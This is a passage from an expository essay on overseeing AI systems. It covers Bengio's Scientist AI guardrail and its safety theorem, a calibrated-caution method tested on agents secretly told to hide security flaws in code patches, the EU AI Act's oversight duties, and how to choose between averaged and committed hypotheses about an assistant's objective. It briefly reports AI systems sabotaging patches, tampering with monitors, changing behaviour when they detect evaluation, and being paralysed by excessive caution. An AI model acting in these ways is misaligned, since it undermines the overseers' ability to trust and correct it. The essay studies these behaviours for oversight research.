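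Even a guardrail that used the true hypothesis allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold limited the risk of each action but not the total risk over a game. A game could last 25 turns, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The same paper gives an example of why an overseer might keep two hypotheses that no past evidence can separate. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the monitoring system records harm. Their predictions match while the monitor works, but after it fails, the records fit the second hypothesis better. A worst-case guardrail that still includes both can refuse the first attempt to tamper with the monitor, if tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis. An overseer who had kept only the second hypothesis would see nothing wrong with that attempt.

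### Scientist AI

In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system could help scientists and also check the actions of more dangerous AI agents. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a more detailed design for its predictor and a safety argument.

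The design starts by rewriting the training data. Most text becomes a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. An essay claiming that the Earth is flat is recorded only as somebody's claim, and the system has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should make the predictor less likely to simply imitate what people say.

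The predictor, *Q*, is a neural network trained to approximate the posterior probability of any statement *y* in a context *x*. The exact posterior is $P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$, where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is the rewritten data. Nobody can compute this exactly for so many statements. *Q* can give a quick estimate in one step, or it can use a second network, the Explainer, which proposes statements that would help explain the answer. *Q* judges how likely those statements are to be true, and the system averages over several samples. In simplified form,

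$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k),$$

where each $z_k$ is a sampled set of explanatory statements with their truth values.

For the account merger, the Explainer might propose "the assistant matches postal addresses." *Q* would assign this statement a probability of 0.05, and would assign harm a probability of 0.3 if the statement is true. The system can return the proposed statements with the final probability to show how it reached its answer. Unlike the explanations that language models write after answering, these statements are used to calculate the answer. An overseer could also ask for the probability of harm assuming a particular statement is true, and then assuming it is false.

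The trace can still omit something important. With 20 simple random samples, there is a 36% chance that the postal-address statement is false in all of them, in which case the system would report 0.001 instead of 0.016. A well-trained Explainer could reduce this risk by concentrating on statements that matter to the answer. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might contain information that is never expressed in words.

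The guardrail measures the risk that an action adds as a difference in the log-odds of harm *H*:

$$\Delta = \big[\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{act}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{abstain})\big]_+, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. If the merger raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.016, the odds rise about sixteenfold and Δ is 2.8. A guardrail with a threshold of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which blocks anything that raises the odds tenfold, would stop the merger. If the histories already had a 1% chance of being lost, Δ would be only 0.5 and the guardrail would allow the merger.

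Because the guardrail uses odds, it is strict about small risks, treating a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 like a rise from 1% to 9%. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe. *Q* is an approximate average, so an unlikely hypothesis influences the guardrail only in proportion to its weight, unlike in the worst-case rule of 2024.

### What the safety theorem leaves out

The theorem is about the training of the predictor. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. At any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most

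$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The theorem groups untrained predictors by how well they score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. The inequality follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small, and nobody can compute either one in practice.

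Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each user. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But neural networks often make many mistakes for the same reason. One blind spot about manipulation could cause most of the 10,000 errors, so the real probability could be vastly higher.

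They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. That removes an obvious pressure toward manipulation, but dangerous predictors could still become more common if they happen to share features that training favors.

The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's own estimates. If the data don't reveal a hazard, or the prior gives it too little weight, a predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still approve a harmful action. The accuracy argument assumes that the list of possible causal models includes a correct one, which rules out misspecification. Even with a perfect posterior, individually acceptable risks could add up. If each of 100 releases multiplies the odds of harm by 1.05, the odds rise by a factor of more than 130. The safety case must therefore also assume that the guardrail keeps the total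 risk within the limit.

The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, hostile queries, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of the predictor. According to interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio now believes the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice, and that it may come too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so quickly.

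### The problem of paralysis

A system that takes every plausible warning seriously might never do anything. One commenter on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* gives the example of a hypothesis that harm occurs whenever people wouldn't understand what is going on. This hypothesis is simple, and past data may never refute it, so its weight might not be very low. A worst-case rule that included this hypothesis would block every action that people didn't fully understand, including many that make an advanced AI useful.

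The natural reply is to use expected harm instead and refer doubtful cases to a person. This is less extreme, but a strict guardrail can still block every unfamiliar action. Suppose this hypothesis has a weight of 0.02 and always predicts harm from unfamiliar actions, while every other hypothesis gives them a 0.001 probability of harm. The average probability is then about 0.021. If the risk of doing nothing is 0.001, acting raises the estimated odds of harm about twentyfold, which is more than a guardrail with a tenfold limit would allow.

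Doing nothing can also be harmful. Another commenter points out that a system biased toward inaction would never pull the lever in a trolley problem. A third replies that this may be acceptable in early systems, because an AI that can't take charge of a burning airplane could still invent new technology or help design safer successors. The bigger danger, on this view, is that developers will keep lowering a paralyzed system's caution until it does something useful. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help.

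### Adjusting caution from experience

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that finds the level of caution automatically. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, several overseers, which may be small AI models, score each action that a stronger AI proposes. They also score a safe baseline action, such as doing nothing. The system then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

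$$U(a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

*U(a)* is the stronger AI's own rating, $q_i$ is the score from overseer *i*, and $a_0$ is the baseline. The sum measures how far the action departs from the baseline in the overseers' judgment. The overseers don't have to agree on what would be best, but the sum penalizes large improvements on the baseline as well as large declines.

The caution level $\lambda_t$ changes after every action:

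$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, α is now the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the steps. With a target of 5%, one failure raises caution by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. If a high enough λ always leads to the harmless baseline, the average loss after *t* + 1 actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1},$$

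where $\bar\lambda$ is that safe level and $\lambda_0$ is the starting level. The second term shrinks toward zero, and the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough patch for each. With probability one half, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw four random files from the project and scored the patches. The quick patch was the baseline. The last column of the table shows the expected number of problems solved by choosing randomly between the quick and thorough patches, at the same rate of sabotage.

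| Method | Sabotaged patches used | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The sabotage rate stayed near or below the target, as the theory predicts, but the overseers added little. At the 5% target, the method solved about two more problems out of 300 than a random choice would. The rate also tracked the target with only one overseer, which suggests that most of the control came from the feedback and not from the overseers' ability to recognize sabotage. The feedback still helped when conditions changed. After the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the method stayed within about two points of its target, while a majority vote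 with an adjustable threshold went well above it.

The results were better in text-based adventure games, where five overseers watched for problems such as dishonesty and unfairness. In one game, an unconstrained agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent earned about as many points as before. A stricter target of 5% lowered the rate to 6.2% but cut the points by about a quarter.

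The method avoids permanent paralysis because caution falls after each safe action. But this in effect automates what the LessWrong commenter feared, since caution keeps falling until harm occurs at the target rate. That may be acceptable for improper refunds, which the shop can count and afford. It makes no sense for a disaster that must not happen even once, and Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method also needs feedback after each action on whether it was harmful. Their guarantees allow for some noise and delay in that feedback, but an overseer may never discover a well-hidden flaw.

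### Reporting an average with its parts

An overseer learns very little from seeing only that the account merger has a 0.016 chance of causing harm. A breakdown by hypothesis shows that 94% of that risk comes from the least likely one, so the overseer knows to check what happens when two customers share a postal address.

Suppose the merger would save the shop $200, losing the histories would cost $10,000, and a test that reveals how the assistant matches accounts costs $10. Merging without the test has an expected value of about $40. With the test, the shop would cancel the merger in the 5% of cases where the assistant uses postal addresses and save $200 in the others. The expected value would then be about $170, after subtracting $10 for the test and roughly $10 for the remaining 0.001 risk. If every hypothesis predicted the same 0.016 risk, the test would waste $10.

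Besides reporting only an average or committing to a single hypothesis, the system can therefore report the average along with the hypotheses that went into it. This keeps the forecast and gives the overseer definite claims to check. It also makes Bengio's rule of stopping whenever any plausible hypothesis predicts harm more practical, because the system can stop and report which hypothesis a person should investigate. If the same hypothesis about unfamiliar actions causes every refusal, the overseer can examine it once instead of reviewing each refusal from scratch, and may find that the alarm is useless.

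The breakdown also shows how much the average depends on uncertain weights. If the postal-address hypothesis had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the average would fall from 0.016 to 0.004. An overseer who can't justify one weight over the other should treat the average as a rough guide and run the test.

A full list of thousands of hypotheses would be as hard to use as the average. But if the system showed only the largest contributions, it might leave out an important danger whose risk was split among many similar hypotheses. For example, splitting the postal-address hypothesis into 100 versions, one for each way of writing an address, would leave each with less than 1% of the total risk. The report should group hypotheses that the same test would confirm or rule out, and rank the groups by how much they contribute to the predicted harm.

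## Decide when to require a committed hypothesis, and which one

An overseer who has both the average and the hypotheses behind it must still decide which to act on. The average is enough for some jobs, but for others the overseer should adopt one hypothesis, write it down and act on it until evidence overturns it, even though it may well be false.

### Accepting a claim without being sure of it

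The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen explained how this can be reasonable in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true. Accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Unlike belief, acceptance is voluntary. A defense lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for a trial while privately doubting it. Philosophers often contrast acceptance with credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as the weight the overseer gives each refund hypothesis.

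Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, shows why we can't simply accept every claim whose credence passes some threshold. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim with a credence above 0.99 will therefore accept, of each ticket, that it will lose. Together these claims imply that no ticket wins, which is false.

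An overseer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the refund assistant for different shops and knows that an attacker has tampered with exactly one. A manager who accepts that each copy is sound will see no reason to look for the tampered one. A single shop can still reasonably accept that its own copy is sound when it plans tomorrow's staffing. But the security team should work with the probabilities, because its question is about all 1,000 copies, and premises that are safe to accept separately for different purposes may not be safe to combine.

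Acceptance doesn't require high credence, either. The hypothesis that the assistant merges accounts by postal address had a weight of only 0.05. An overseer could still accept it when deciding whether to back up the order histories, because an unnecessary backup costs little and a missing one could cost $10,000. What to accept depends on the consequences of acting on a false claim as well as on how likely the claim is to be true.

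### When to average and when to commit

Averaging works best for frequent, reversible decisions with quick feedback. The shop might use the averaged forecast every morning to decide how many clerks should handle refund complaints. The manager can get the staffing roughly right without knowing why the assistant behaves as it does. If the forecast is wrong, the manager finds out by evening, and updating the weights makes the next day's forecast a little better. Over a long run, the average's total log score can fall behind that of the best hypothesis on the list by at most a fixed amount.

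That guarantee doesn't help if the first serious mistake can't be undone. Before an irreversible action, an overseer should state the claim that would make it safe, such as "the assistant matches customer numbers," and have someone try to refute it. If the overseer can't find out which hypothesis is true, they should still weigh the possibilities instead of acting on the most likely one. For example, if Jill can't find out which drug is the cure, she should prescribe the drug that is safe either way.

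An overseer also has more reason to commit when conditions will differ from those that produced the evidence. Stacking correctly forecast 0.30 for the assistant that pays anyone who mentions a lawyer, because 30% of late customers did. Suppose a consumer website then advises people to mention a lawyer, and the share rises to 80%. The stacked forecast stays at 0.30 until enough new cases come in. An overseer who had committed to the claim about lawyers would forecast 0.80 as soon as the messages changed, but one who had committed to the policy hypothesis would forecast 0.05, which is less accurate than the stacked forecast. Commitment helps in new conditions only if the hypothesis identifies the actual cause, so the overseer should test it before committing by deliberately changing that cause.

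The case for committing to one hypothesis is weaker when someone is searching for actions that exploit the prediction. Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses about fraud give a refund request probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of being fraudulent. The average is 0.4, so a shop that blocks requests at 0.5 will pay. A fraudster who can try many requests will eventually find ones like this, where one hypothesis correctly gives a high probability of fraud but the other two pull the average below the threshold. If the shop commits to the hypothesis that fraudulent requests are for more than $500, no other hypothesis can lower the estimate, but a fraudster who learns of the rule will ask for $499. The one advantage of committing here is that a clerk who sees a run of $499 requests can tell which hypothesis the fraudster is exploiting.

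The last reason to commit to one hypothesis is a duty to explain decisions. If the shop tells a customer that it refused a refund because the purchase was 45 days ago, the customer can check the date and argue about it. A weighted average of three theories is much harder to check or dispute.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act creates duties of this kind for high-risk systems. The refund assistant probably wouldn't count as one, but a system that screens job applicants would. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, says that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do the following:

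- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

None of this requires a committed hypothesis. A provider could probably comply with a system that reports averages, as long as overseers understood them. The duty to detect unexpected performance comes closest to requiring a commitment, because overseers can't notice the unexpected unless they expect something definite. Article 14 does require a commitment in one case. When a remote biometric system identifies somebody, the organization using it may not act on the identification until at least two competent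 people have separately confirmed it. Each person must confirm a definite claim about who was identified, so a high match score isn't enough. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when such an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to say what objective the system has learned.

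The machine learning theorist Ulrike Luxburg doubts that a right to explanation can achieve much when the organization would rather hide its reasons, according to a December 2023 summary of her talk by Jessica, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Different explanation methods often give very different explanations of the same prediction, and small changes to a model can change the explanation. A lender that has refused a loan can therefore choose an explanation that is accurate by some definition but leaves out what matters. A commitment made before the decision is harder to manipulate in this way, because the lender has already stated what its system looks for and what would refute that claim.

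Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports, and those sections include Articles 14 and 26. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the postponed rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so it may have little effect before those dates.

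The technical standards that should spell out these duties are also late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management. What counts as effective oversight under Article 14 will remain uncertain for some time.

A document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, in which the developer describes how its models should behave, gives the overseer one candidate hypothesis, which needs the same tests as the others. It states the intended objective, which may differ from the one the system learned. A specification for the CoinRun agents would have been "get the coin," but the agents ran to the end of the level.

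### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

We have assumed so far that a committed hypothesis predicts somewhat worse than an average. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin challenges a similar assumption about readable models. She argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized facts. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using a defendant's age, sex and number of prior offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret.

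Rudin also gives a general reason to expect this. If many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, there is a good chance at least one is simple enough to read. Rudin is skeptical about keeping the complicated model and explaining it afterward. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

This is persuasive for criminal records and loan applications, but less so for an assistant that reads free-form messages, where nobody has sorted the relevant facts into columns. Even with survey data, the difference in accuracy can be large, as it was between the single readable tree and the 500-tree ensemble in the American income survey. An overseer has to measure how much accuracy is lost on each task.

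The philosopher Alex John London argues that if simpler models are less accurate, doctors should choose the more accurate system. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) summarize his case in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before replying to it. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. He also argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm evidence of a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

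Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody uses it well. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, and they may want different things from it. In one study Hatherley and colleagues cite, some of the medical staff interviewed wanted a tool to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas that a pathologist would examine anyway. For the second group, knowing why the tool had picked an area could matter more than how often it was right.

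Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that explanations added afterward can settle the dispute. For example, a program might highlight the parts of a breast scan that led a system to classify a patient as high-risk. A doctor who disagrees learns which parts affected the result, but gets little reason to change their mind. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation of how a system reached a judgment from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgment is a good one. They think research has mostly neglected justification.

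London's comparison with drugs works well for a system that faces the same kind of cases in use as in its trials, but less well for one whose objective is unknown. Aspirin doesn't act differently in a trial, whereas some AI models can detect signs of evaluation and change their behavior. Hatherley and colleagues show only that a less accurate, more readable system could lead to better results for patients. Whether it does in a particular hospital depends on how much accuracy the doctors give up and how much better they use the more readable system's output.

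### A break-even case

An overseer can put numbers on that comparison, as in this example with illustrative figures. A monitor blocks an AI system's actions when it predicts they will be harmful, and human reviewers look at every action it lets through. One version of the monitor averages many hypotheses and misses 20 of every 1,000 harmful actions, while another relies on one committed hypothesis and misses 30. The reviewers know what the committed monitor checks for, so they have a better idea of what it is likely to miss.

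| | Averaged monitor | Committed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed, per 1,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 55% | 80% |
| Harmful actions that get through | 9 | 6 |

The committed monitor is less accurate, but fewer harmful actions get past it and the reviewers together. In general, write *m* for the number of harmful actions a monitor misses and *c* for the share of them that reviewers catch. Committing is better if

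$$\frac{m_{\text{com}}}{m_{\text{avg}}} < \frac{1 - c_{\text{avg}}}{1 - c_{\text{com}}} = \frac{0.45}{0.20} = 2.25.$$

At these catch rates, the committed monitor is the better choice as long as it misses fewer than 2.25 times as many harmful actions as the averaged one. Here it misses 1.5 times as many, 30 compared with 20. With those numbers of misses, the committed monitor is better only if reviewers catch more than 70% of the harmful actions it overlooks. If they caught 65%, an average of 10.5 harmful actions would get through, which is more than with the averaged monitor.

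The result also depends on how many of the passed actions the reviewers can examine. If they have time for only one in ten, they catch 5.5% of the averaged monitor's misses and 8% of the committed one's. About 19 harmful actions then get past both the averaged monitor and the reviewers, compared with about 28 for the committed monitor. The committed monitor is better only if the reviewers examine at least 77% of the actions it passes. That is usually impossible for a system that takes millions of actions a day, so the shop should use the averaged monitor, which is more accurate.

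The decision therefore depends on the catch rates, which the overseer should measure rather than guess. In the apartment experiments, seeing how a model worked sometimes made people worse at noticing its mistakes, so reviewers might do worse with the committed monitor. The overseer can measure the rates by randomly assigning reviewers to the two monitors and including known harmful actions among the ones they review. These must be actions that the reviewer's monitor misses, since obvious ones would make the measured catch rates too high.

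A small test won't settle the matter. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which is on both sides of the 70% they need. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. (The 55% needs measuring as well, and the break-even point moves with it.)

The overseer could also combine the two by letting the averaged monitor block actions and giving reviewers the committed hypothesis as a guide. If the reviewers still caught 80%, only 4 harmful actions would get through. They might catch fewer, because the guide would describe what a different monitor misses, so this arrangement needs to be tested separately.

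### The most probable hypothesis may not predict best

An overseer who decides to commit still has to choose a hypothesis. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, showed that the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight is often the wrong choice for prediction.

Suppose the overseer wants to predict how much money the assistant will pay on a late request. Two facts might matter: whether the customer mentions a lawyer and how late the request is. One model uses neither fact and predicts the same amount for everyone, a second uses only the mention of a lawyer, and a third uses both. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first model is the most probable, but the two that use the mention of a lawyer have a combined probability of 0.6, so the overseer should think it more likely than not that mentioning a lawyer matters.

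Barbieri and Berger define a fact's inclusion probability as the total weight of the models that use it. Here it is 0.6 for *x*₁ and 0.3 for *x*₂. The median probability model uses exactly those facts whose inclusion probability is at least 0.5, so in this case it uses only *x*₁.

The reason is that the average is the best prediction under squared error, so the best single model is the one whose predictions are closest to the average's. Under Barbieri and Berger's simplest conditions, the expected squared distance between the two is

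$$R = \sum_i b_i^2\, q_i\,(l_i - p_i)^2.$$

Here $l_i$ is 1 if the model uses fact *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the inclusion probability. The fact's estimated effect is $b_i$, and $q_i$ is the fact's average squared value in future cases. The next table sets $b_i^2 q_i$ to 1 for both facts.

| Model | Weight | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.4 | 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45 |
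| Lawyer only | 0.3 | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 |
| Lawyer and lateness | 0.3 | 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 |

Each term in the sum is smallest when the model includes facts with a probability above 0.5 and leaves out those below 0.5. The lawyer-only model would therefore stay first whatever the size of the two effects.

The proof applies to linear models with bell-shaped noise and predictions scored by squared error. It also requires the facts to be uncorrelated in future cases, and each fact to have the same estimated effect in every model that uses it. The median model must also be on the list. It always is if the list includes every combination of facts, or if the models are nested, with each adding something to the one before.

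The three models in the example are nested, and for nested models Barbieri and Berger prove the result even when the facts are correlated. Their proof for this case assumes that future cases resemble the data and that each model's estimates equal the ordinary least-squares estimates multiplied by a constant shared by all the models. The overseer can find the median model in a nested list by adding up the weights, starting with the simplest model, until the total reaches 0.5. In the example, the total rises from 0.4 to 0.7 at the lawyer-only model, so that model is the median.

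Barbieri and Berger call these conditions quite strong, but the median model also did well when they didn't hold. In a well-known dataset with 13 observations and four possible predictors, the most probable model had a weight of 0.28 and a distance of 8.19 from the average, while the median model had a weight of 0.19 and a distance of 0.18. In a simulation where no model on the list was true, the median model had a smaller error than the most probable one in eight of nine settings and tied in the other. The median model usually did about as well as averaging.

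The median model can fail badly when the list contains near-duplicates. Suppose every model on the list uses at most one fact, and three of the facts are whether the customer mentions a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. If customers who mention one nearly always mention the others, each fact has an inclusion probability of about a third. The median model then uses none of them, although legal threats of some kind almost certainly matter. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, studied a similar case in which models on the list can include any combination of exact copies of a fact. Under one common kind of prior, the best single model includes at least one copy if the probability that any of them belongs is above 0.5. The overseer therefore needs to ask whether legal threats matter before asking which of the three words matters.

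Barbieri and colleagues conclude that correlation usually makes the median model only slightly worse and harms the most probable model more. Their numerical evidence comes mainly from cases with two variables, so the effect with dozens of variables is less certain.

Hypotheses about objectives aren't usually lists of facts, and most have no inclusion probabilities, but for prediction an overseer should still choose the hypothesis closest to the average in the cases that matter. In the original refund example, the average was 0.415 and the closest hypothesis was fast closing, at 0.6, which also had the lowest weight, 0.2. Adopting it would give an overseer the best single forecast for setting a budget, but an 80% chance of repairing the wrong thing if they used it to decide what to repair.

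The choice should therefore depend on the overseer's purpose. To find a fault, the overseer should start with a hypothesis that is probable and easy to test. To prevent a disaster, the overseer may need to act on the most dangerous hypothesis that is still plausible, as with the postal addresses. Barbieri and Berger recommend a single model only when an outside constraint rules out averaging, and say that for one isolated prediction "choosing a specific model makes little sense."

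### A text that people can predict from

All of these rules choose from an existing list of hypotheses. Imitative generalization instead searches for a new hypothesis, written as text that people can read and use. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea in *Learning the Prior* (2020), and Beth Barnes explained it further in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021).

The problem they start from is that a network trained on labeled examples may do well on similar cases and then go wrong on new ones, for reasons nobody can see. So instead of training a network to give the answers directly, developers search for a text *z* that helps people give them. The best text maximizes

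$$\log P_{\text{people}}(z) + \sum_i \log P_{\text{people}}(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the text before they see the data. The second measures how well people who have read the text predict the known answers. People then use the highest-scoring text to answer the new questions. People would be far too slow to try every text, so developers would train models to imitate their judgments of how plausible a text is and what it implies.

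Suppose the shop has records of 50 late requests. The assistant paid 15 of them, and all 15 customers had mentioned a lawyer. One text reads, "The assistant refuses late requests, apart from occasional mistakes." Another reads, "The assistant refuses late requests unless the customer mentions a lawyer." Clerks who read either text give a probability of 0.95 to whatever it predicts. The first text's predictions are right for 35 requests and wrong for 15, for a log score of −46.7. The second text's predictions are right for all 50, for a score of −2.6. Even if the clerks had initially thought the second text 1,000 times less plausible, which would lower its total by 6.9, it would still score far higher than the first.

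The clerks can also apply the second text to a case that wasn't in the records. If a customer writes "my sister is a judge," a clerk has to decide whether that is close enough to mentioning a lawyer. The clerk may be wrong, but people can understand and discuss the question, whereas nobody would know it had come up if a network handled the case.

The search is the hard part, because the number of possible texts is enormous. Investigator agents in *AuditBench* often had the evidence and still failed to think of the right hypothesis. For a complicated system, the best text might also be longer than anyone could read. People would then need AI assistants to help them use it, and would have to oversee those assistants too. A search that rewards texts for persuading people could also find ones that mislead them, such as a plausible account that scores well on the records for the wrong reasons.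 Christiano and Barnes were proposing a direction for research, and the overseer of an actual system can't yet rely on it. But an overseer can use the same test to choose between two equally plausible statements of a hypothesis, by picking the one from which clerks predict more accurately.

### What a commitment should contain

A usable commitment must state the claim, what it predicts, how much weight rival hypotheses have, what would refute it, and who acts if it is refuted. The table shows what the shop's overseer might write after discovering the effect of mentioning a lawyer.

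| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant pays late requests only when the customer threatens legal action. |
| Predictions | It pays at least 90% of late requests with a legal threat and at most 5% of those without one. |
| Weights | This claim 0.70; it pays angry customers 0.15; it pleases all customers 0.05; none of these 0.10. |
| Refutation | It pays four or more of the next 20 late requests from angry customers who make no legal threat. |
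| Action | The shift manager sends all late requests to clerks the same day. The engineer in charge reports on the cause within a week. |

The refutation test uses angry customers because the claim and its main rival make different predictions about them. Like the shop's earlier test of the policy hypothesis, this test is unlikely to refute a true claim. If the assistant pays nine out of ten angry customers, the claim will almost certainly fail the test. The shop needn't wait for 20 such customers, because it can edit old requests and rerun them, as CHIVE does. The weight on "none of these" is a guess, because a hypothesis with no content makes no predictions, so Bayes' rule can't update it. It is still worth writing down as a reminder that the list may be incomplete.

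The people named under "Action" must be able to do what the entry says. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it. They also distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects or stops individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone watches results over time and retrains or redesigns the system. The shop needs both, because the shift manager can stop a payment but can't retrain the assistant, and the engineer may not see the problem until the payments have gone out.

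Writing down a single claim could make people too sure of it. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading explanations, but their accuracy hardly changed, and a confident sentence in an official document might have the same effect. The best protection is to keep the weight next to the claim. Anyone who reads the shop's note can see that the overseer gives the claim a 30% chance of being wrong.

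Other people can also use the weights to check the overseer. If an overseer makes 40 commitments with a weight of 0.70 each, about 12 should turn out to be false. If 25 do, the record makes it obvious that the overseer is overconfident. Averages can create false confidence too, as when the fast-closing hypothesis received nearly all the weight even though the assistant was responding to lawyers. A shop that had only watched the average would have had no specific claim to check.

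None of this works if nobody runs the test, or if the overseer quietly rewrites the claim each time it fails. The shop should give the test to someone who didn't write the claim, keep every earlier version of the note, and set an expiry date. If that date passes without a test, the clerks should go back to approving late refunds themselves.
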